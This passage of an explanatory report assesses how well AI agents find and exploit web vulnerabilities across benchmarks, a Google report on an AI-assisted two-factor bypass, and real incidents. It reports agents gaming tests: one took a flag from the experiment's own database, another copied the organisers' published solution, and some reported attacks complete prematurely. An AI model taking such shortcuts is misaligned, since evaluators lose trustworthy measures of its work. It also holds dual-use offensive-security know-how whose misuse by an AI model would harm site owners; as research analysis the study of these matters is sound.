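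AWE's results on cross-site scripting also suggest that feedback matters. AWE first submits harmless marker strings to see where they reappear in the page, then tests which characters the site filters out. The model uses this information to write an attack, and a real browser checks whether the script runs. AWE solved seven more cross-site scripting exercises than MAPTA, although AWE used a weaker model. MAPTA relied heavily on curl, which fetches a page without running its scripts.

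But AWE solved only 54 exercises overall, compared with MAPTA's 80. Its scope excluded logic flaws, and it did much worse than MAPTA on privilege escalation. Codex with GPT-5.5 later did better than AWE on cross-site scripting without any of AWE's special procedures, so a stronger model can replace much of this help.

### Real access-control flaws

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 flaws from 25 open-source projects, all published in 2025 or later. They gave an agent running MiniMax-2.5 the source code of each application to audit, and it found 3 of the 30 flaws. The agent had up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished.

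The researchers then had agents list every route in the application and examine them one at a time. This raised the total to 18 with the same model. In the full system, ABSENTIA, each agent also had to state what its route should guarantee and describe a request that would break the guarantee. That raised the total only to 19 but cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

None of these agents ran the application, so feedback from the target cannot explain the improvement. The undirected agent failed mostly because it looked at too little of the code. Because the agents did not test their findings on a running application, they raised false alarms. A stronger language model confirmed 51% of a sample of ABSENTIA's reports, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

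Duarte and colleagues also ran ABSENTIA on injection flaws in artificial test programs. It flagged 85% of the vulnerable Python cases and all the vulnerable Java ones, compared with 63% of the real access-control flaws. However, it also flagged 42% of the safe Python cases and 62% of the safe Java ones. The artificial programs were probably easier than the real applications, so this is only weak evidence that injection flaws are easier to find than access-control flaws.

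FLINT, a system by Yang, Kang and colleagues, assumes that every access to a record a visitor selects needs a check. The language model can point to code that may restrict access, but an ordinary program checks whether that code compares the visitor with the record's owner or restricts access in some other valid way. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model on its own flagged 46.7%. FLINT also found 112 previously unknown flaws that an attacker could exploit.

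FLINT shows that a fairly general check for access-control flaws is possible if the tester has the source code. The check tests whether the code restricts access at all, which is easier than testing whether the restriction matches the owner's wishes. A bug hunter on HackerOne usually has no source code and so could not use this check.

Even repairing a known access-control flaw requires some idea of what the owner intended. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), models repaired an average of 38% of 46 real flaws in a single turn, and 66% with feedback and help finding the relevant code. The paper identifies working out each application's precise intended policy as the next step towards practical automated repair.

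### Real logic flaws

The 132 flaws in AnonVul, a benchmark by Yang, Xu and colleagues, all depend on an application's own rules. Many are access-control flaws, so "business logic" here covers more than errors like the teapot shop's repeated discount. The researchers disguised each application by changing its name and other identifying details. Six agents each attempted every flaw twice, once with the source code and once without, with limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt.

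The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of attempts, and the six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Success varied by type in roughly the order the feedback explanation predicts. The agents' combined success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher on access-control flaws than on other flaws, and 11.9 points lower on workflow flaws. They never found a flaw that depended on the meaning of data or its context.

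These rates understate what the agents found, because AnonVul counts only the chosen flaw. In Gitea, a code-hosting program, the chosen flaw let users with read-only access retrieve an unpublished release. Working without the source code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea but missed this one, because it did not realise that the release was unpublished.

Agents most often failed because they didn't work out the relevant rule. This was the problem in 35% of the 1,353 failed attempts, and in 59% of Opus 4.8's. Weaker agents more often got stuck in repetitive searches or lost the accounts and records they needed for a test. As models get better at carrying out attacks, understanding the owner's rules may therefore become a larger share of the remaining difficulty.

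Training data also made a large difference. When the researchers restored the applications' names and versions for 20 of the flaws, successes rose from 51 to 98 out of 240 attempts. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, they rose from 2 to 12 out of 12. Some agents recalled old flaws, while others recalled how the product worked, which could help them infer its rules. Recall sometimes misled them, and 17 attempts that had succeeded when the application was disguised failed when it was named.

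This supports the training data explanation more strongly than the exercises do, although it concerns knowledge of particular products more than knowledge of web hacking. An agent would have much less to recall about a company's custom-built refund system.

### The two-factor bypass

The zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI used a logic flaw in a real web-based administration tool to bypass two-factor login. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the attacker first needed a valid username and password. The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

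Google classed the bypass as a "high-level semantic logic flaw" rather than memory corruption or careless handling of input. The program required users to pass a second check, but its built-in assumption about whom to trust contradicted that rule.

This makes it an unusually accessible logic flaw. The code contained both the rule and the exception to it, so a model could notice the contradiction without knowing the owner's business. Success was also easy to check, because the attacker either got in without the second factor or did not. The repeated discount involves no such contradiction, because nobody wrote a rule against it.

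Google had high confidence that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence it describes comes from the script, which had long explanatory comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

Google also judged that leading models were good at spotting such contradictions but struggled with complicated permission systems in large organisations. Attackers seem to be trying to improve models' performance on logic flaws. Some experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 old cases from WooYun, a Chinese bug-bounty platform. Google thought the add-on could steer a model towards logic flaws it might otherwise overlook.

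### What human hunters may still do better

Kara Sprague of HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in human hackers, told Zorz in an interview that people still find some flaws more reliably than AI. Besides refund abuse, her examples were an approval step that someone can bypass and several harmless behaviours that together let an attacker take over an account. She also thought people were better at judging how much a flaw matters to the organisation.

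AnonVul supports part of her argument. Agents did worst where they had to understand a workflow or the meaning of data, and they sometimes failed to combine facts they already had. In Keycloak, a login system, agents noticed that one kind of token could be exchanged for another and that a user's account was disabled. None of the 12 attempts tested whether the exchange would let someone impersonate the disabled user.

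But agents can sometimes combine harmless features. GPT-5.6 Sol's WordPress exploit joined one injection flaw to several ordinary features of the software. Codex also succeeded in 12 of 14 attempts at business logic exercises, so "business logic" covers some fairly easy flaws.

Sprague also argued that adding more models brings fewer new perspectives than adding more people, especially when the models have similar training data. Of the 63 flaws solved in AnonVul, 43 were found by at least two of the six agents, so the agents' abilities overlapped a good deal. The other 20 were each found by only one agent, which suggests that using several models is still worthwhile.

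None of these studies gave human hunters the same flaws, time and budget as the agents, so they do not measure the size of the human advantage. Sprague declined to predict how long that advantage would last. Yang, Xu and colleagues retried ten flaws that all six agents had missed, adding two newer models and allowing an hour and $50 per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts, more than any other model. Safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so its ability to find these flaws is unknown.

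## Can agents find new web flaws without hints?

A bug hunter who attacks the teapot shop doesn't know whether it has a flaw, which page to test or what a successful attack would look like. Most tests of agents supply at least one of these facts. The organisers may name the flaw, limit the search to one small site, or hide a flag that shows when an attack has worked.

The explanations predict different results when researchers remove the hints. If agents rely on remembered attacks, they should do much worse on unpublished flaws. If they rely on quick and certain feedback, they should be hurt less by a flaw being new than by the lack of a clearly marked goal. If they succeed because of web development skill, they should cope with unfamiliar code, although they may still struggle to decide where to look. The explanation that the mix of targets is biased gives no clear prediction, because the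 tasks in these tests are fixed.

Agents from 2025 did much worse without hints, often because they searched in the wrong places. By late 2026, agents had found many web flaws that nobody had reported, but people had usually chosen which software to search and often which type of flaw to look for.

### What a hint is worth

In 2025, *BountyBench* gave five agents the source code of 25 systems, which contained 40 flaws that had earned bounties. The researchers varied how much they told the agents about the flaws. When told nothing, an agent had to find a flaw and exploit it. In the other three settings, it received the general type of weakness, the type and the title of the bounty report, or the full report on a particular flaw.

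In *BountyBench*, agents had three attempts at each task. With no information about the flaws, the best agents found 2 of 40 (5%). With the full report, the best agent exploited 27 (67.5%). Telling agents only the type of weakness raised the total bounty value of the flaws they found from $5,825 to $8,830.

The gap between 5% and 67.5% exaggerates the difficulty of finding flaws. Agents given the full report also got instructions for reproducing the flaw and a check that defined success. An agent without information could find a genuine flaw outside the 40 and get no credit for it, unless its exploit visibly damaged the system. The result is therefore consistent with both the training-data explanation and the feedback explanation. It is also old, since the agents ran on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

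*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, from June 2026, more carefully separated finding flaws from exploiting them. It tested five open-source hacking agents, all running Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 published web flaws. Each agent first had to examine the target and name the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue. If it failed, the researchers told it the right entry. Every agent then had to exploit the flaw. The researchers ran every test twice, once with a library of tested exploit templates and once without.

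| Agent | Named, no library | Exploited, no library | Named, with library | Exploited, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Deceptioon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the library, the agents found and exploited flaws at similar rates, naming 54% of them on average and exploiting 57%. With the library, they named 87% and exploited 75%, so finding was the easier stage. The study's summary concludes that agents are much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but it compares exploitation rates of up to 90% from runs with the library to recall of about 50% from runs without it.

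Separating the stages is still useful because a system could score low on an ordinary test even if it is quite good at exploitation. Without the library, Hexstrike-AI named 27 flaws and exploited 33. An ordinary test would credit only the flaws that Hexstrike-AI could both name and exploit, which could be from 10 to 27, depending on the overlap.

The library's large effect supports the training data explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether agents can find new flaws. A new flaw has no catalogue entry to name, and an agent could exploit the teapot shop's search box without knowing of any such entry.

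An earlier test also suggests that agents struggle with more than finding flaws. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed set of tools to collect information about 12 vulnerable web systems, then tested nine older models on the later stages. The models averaged only about 0.25 out of 1 at choosing the next attack and at writing the exploit. The best automated system completed 31% of its full attacks.

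### Thirty exercises without official solutions

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* used 30 of XBOW's web exercises, covering 14 classes of flaw. XBOW has published no official solutions, so the researchers solved all 30 by hand to see where agents went wrong. Each agent received the site's address and instructions to find the flag, but not the type of flaw.

GPT-5 solved 19 of the 30 exercises in at least one of three attempts. When the researchers added a second agent to criticise its actions and a third to plan the attack, the total stayed at 19, but the number solved in all three attempts rose from 12 to 16. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, also solved 19, with one attempt at each. The older GPT-4.1 solved 9.

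The planner identified the right flaw in 23 exercises, and the agents then exploited 19 of those. They failed on all seven that the planner did not recognise. Recognition was therefore the larger obstacle, but the failures had several causes:

- The planner recognised all three cross-site scripting flaws, but the agents had no browser in which to run a script. These exercises account for three of the four failures after the flaw had been identified.
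- Blind SQL injection and some command injection took long sequences of requests, and the agents lost track of what they had learned.
- A race condition required simultaneous requests. The researchers' own agents could send only one at a time, and Claude Code did not realise that it needed to send several.
- On business logic flaws, the agents looked for injection and configuration mistakes instead of working out what the application was supposed to do.

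The failures without a browser support the feedback explanation, since the agents knew the attack but could not see its effect. The business logic failures fit the training data explanation better, because the agents kept trying familiar attacks on a new kind of problem.

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* concludes that the shared ceiling of 19 suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. Results from the full set of 104 exercises make this unlikely. Dhakal and colleagues found that Codex, also using GPT-5, succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts at business logic exercises. Even if all three failures fell on the three business logic exercises in the smaller test, Codex would still have succeeded in half of its six attempts at them, assuming both studies labelled the exercises in the same way.

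Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the full set, also without being told the type of flaw. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies are building more realistic tests because fixed challenges no longer show how the best models behave.

### Ready-made exploits on 300 servers

A widely reported result from June 2026 seems to show that agents need very few hints. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models only a server's network address and asked them to take control of the server. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 69.3% of servers.

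The test used 300 servers built from 30 published flaws, with each flaw in ten servers. Half of the servers also ran one secure program, and the other half ran three, so the agent had to work out which program to attack. Gemini scored 69.3% on the half with one secure program and 68.7% on the half with three, succeeding on 207 of the 300 servers. The weakest model scored 12.0% and 10.7%.

These figures count a server as compromised if at least one of three attempts succeeded. If every server had been equally hard, a success rate of about 32% per attempt would have produced Gemini's result. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of servers, because ten servers with the same flaw are not ten independent tests.

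The agents had a large hint of another kind, because their tools included Metasploit, a free library of ready-made exploits. In a typical run, an agent scanned the server, identified its software and searched Metasploit for a matching exploit. The test therefore measured a model's ability to choose and configure an existing exploit more than its ability to find a flaw.

The failures confirm that the agents' results depended heavily on their tools. Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of the failures to inadequate tools, as when Metasploit had no exploit for a flaw in the business software OFBiz, and another 42% to agents using the tools badly. Some agents missed the vulnerable program because they scanned too few ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections. Others searched for an exact version number when the library listed only the product's name.

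Gemini also exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that became public three months after the model's training data ended. The model could not have learned about the flaw in training, but somebody had already added an exploit to Metasploit. That exploit took the place of knowledge from training, as the exploit templates did in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. This supports a broad version of the training data explanation, in which agents need access to accounts of past attacks but need not have learned them in training. The 30 flaws also include several in file servers, databases and other programs that are not web applications, so the result is not limited to web applications.

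### Ten challenges based on real break-ins

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* directly varied the scope of the search. Wiz is a cloud security company, and Irregular tests AI models for security risks. In mid-to-late 2025, the two companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real break-ins and hid a flag in each. An experienced penetration tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then all solved the same nine.

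| Flaw | Cost per success | Bounty listed |
|---|---|---|
| Login bypass on an app-building site | Under $1 | None |
| Access-control flaw, found through exposed API documentation | Under $1 | $3,000 |
| Database open to the internet | Under $1 | None |
| Folder of uploads open to the internet | $1–10 | $5,000 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| Cloud storage that an attacker can take over | Under $1 | $2,000 |
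| Server-side request forgery that exposes cloud credentials | $1–10 | $27,500 |
| Secrets in public code repositories | Not solved | $12,000 |
| Debugging page that exposes the server's memory | Under $1 | $4,800 |
| Session logic flaw | $1–10 | $20,000 |

The costs include failed runs but not building the agent. On the open folder, the request forgery and the session logic flaw, models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. At about $2 a run and a 30% success rate, the expected cost of one success is $2 / 0.3, or about $6.70. The chance of at least one success in five runs is 83% at a 30% success rate and 99% at 60%. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may therefore not mind an unreliable agent.

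The cheap access-control flaw and the partly solved session logic flaw suggest that agents can handle more than injection. But as in XBOW's exercises, the task designers had already decided what the visitor was not supposed to see when they placed the flag.

On the site with the debugging page, an agent identified Spring Boot, a popular framework for Java applications, from the timestamp format and message structure of an ordinary "page not found" error. The agent then went straight to a page that Spring Boot sites sometimes expose by mistake, and got the flag in six steps. This strongly supports the training data explanation, although an experienced Java developer might also have recognised the message.

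The login bypass seems to have relied more on web development skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the site's public API documentation, found a function for creating an app, and discovered that the function returned a session token. It then used the token to open a protected chat page. The whole process took 23 steps.

The agents had more trouble when the solution was not in an obvious place. To find the open "uploads" folder, they wrote their own scripts with short lists of likely names instead of using a standard tool with a long list. If their list didn't include "uploads", they moved on to looking for more sophisticated flaws and failed. On the one unsolved challenge, they kept attacking the website, and none searched the company's public code for passwords.

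The researchers then removed the hint about where to look and pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all ten sites. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, they asked the agents for all ten flags. The agents found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and often abandoned promising leads, while the human tester concentrated on whatever looked interesting.

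The extra programs barely affected the best model Luo and colleagues tested, probably because four programs on one server are still not much to search. An agent searching a whole domain can waste effort in many more ways.

The broad test used the same flaws and flags as the focused one, so unfamiliar flaws and unmarked goals can't explain the drop. The most likely cause is poor judgment about where to search. This fits both the web development and the feedback explanations, because skill at building websites and feedback from a server don't help much in choosing which of ten sites to attack first.

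### A blank page and 500 tool calls

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real incident in which Wiz's monitoring detected someone using a customer's cloud credentials from an unfamiliar computer. The server involved showed visitors only a blank error page, and the investigators wanted to know how the attacker had got in.

An agent received three folders that an initial search of the server had found. Over about an hour and roughly 500 tool calls, it tried one advanced attack after another. It concluded that the server had a complicated flaw in its handling of stored data objects, but the agent exploited nothing.

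A human investigator then searched the server again with a list of 350,000 possible paths, up from about 60,000 in the first search. This revealed the control page of a messaging program, which still had its default password. Messages in the program contained the stolen credentials. The investigator needed about five minutes.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agent because its starting information pointed to the wrong folders, and the investigator had watched it fail before trying something else. A longer list might have helped the agent just as much. However, the agent did not search more widely, although it was free to do so.

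A bad hint can evidently be worse than no hint. The agent already knew many attacks, so more training data on them would probably not have helped. The incident fits the feedback explanation better, because the agent got no response showing that it was getting closer or looking in the wrong place. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the agent belonged to the same generation as the models in the ten challenges.

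### Knowing when to stop

A flag gives an agent a signal of success and a reason to keep working until it succeeds. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents without such a signal reported more false positives, exaggerated minor findings and struggled to distinguish useful access from noise. These observations match what the feedback explanation predicts, but the researchers published no counts.

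In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each attacked the same server 100 times and had to decide for themselves when they were finished. The server ran Juice Shop, an OWASP practice shop with an SQL injection flaw, along with a remote login with a weak password and a file server open to anyone. The prompt specified the tools to use and the order of the attacks, and the program controlling the models told them to continue when they got stuck.

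| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | Runs that exploited the SQL injection flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 44 |

Claude's figure is misleadingly low because overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short its other 39 runs. It succeeded in every run it was able to finish. Qwen failed in 52 runs because it reported that the attack was complete before it had broken into all three services. A check that counted the services would have corrected this mistake, but the stronger models rarely needed one.

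The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can find new flaws, because the target was a practice application and the prompt supplied the plan. It does show that a few runs reveal little about a model's ability. A model with Qwen's 25% success rate would fail three times in a row about 42% of the time, and Erdem notes that earlier studies typically ran each model between one and ten times.

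Flags also have a disadvantage, since an agent can look for the flag instead of the flaw. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, one agent found a way past a site's script filter but ignored it and searched the site's images for the flag. One of Wiz and Irregular's agents gave up on its target, found an open connection to a database used to run the experiment, and took the flag from there.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how common such shortcuts are. They examined the records of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 240 challenges in several fields of hacking. The models recovered 1,056 flags:

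- In 72.9% of cases, the record showed a real attack on the target.
- In another 10.9%, the model had worked out the flag by reasoning, which human reviewers confirmed.
- The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases the flag was simply exposed, and in 17 the model had remembered it or looked it up.

In one of the 17 cases, an agent running Opus 4.8 could not connect to a web challenge, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. Such cases made up only 1.6% of the total, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the training data explanation, that models succeed by remembering answers.

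The audit cannot rule out a subtler form of recall, in which a model remembers the method, carries it out, and gets credit for a real attack. This may be why the comparison of old challenges with live competitions attributed much more of agents' success to recall than the audit did.

### Agents that choose where to look

Some later results suggest that agents chose poorly where to search partly because of how people organised them. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in AI code review that compared agents that each worked alone on an assigned part of the code with a group of agents that could choose where to look, specialise, share tools and review each other's findings.

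The group found many flaws that the assigned agents missed, and kept finding them at a roughly constant rate. Its bigger budget was part of the reason, but PentesterLab thought coordination had also changed how the agents searched. The two arrangements found few of the same flaws, so a company might want to use both. These results do not contradict Wiz and Irregular's, because these agents were reading code, while Wiz and Irregular's had to explore live sites.

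The clearest evidence on new flaws comes from real software. Claude Code found 24 previously unknown cross-site scripting flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced a WordPress exploit. Neither could have relied on remembering the flaw, because no answer had been published. Their success may instead come from knowledge of general attack patterns, development skill or reliable checks.

Both searches still included hints. Claude Code was told which type of flaw to look for and could read the source code. Kues had told GPT-5.6 Sol that a flaw existed. This may have partly served the same purpose as a flag, by giving the model a definite goal and a reason not to stop early.
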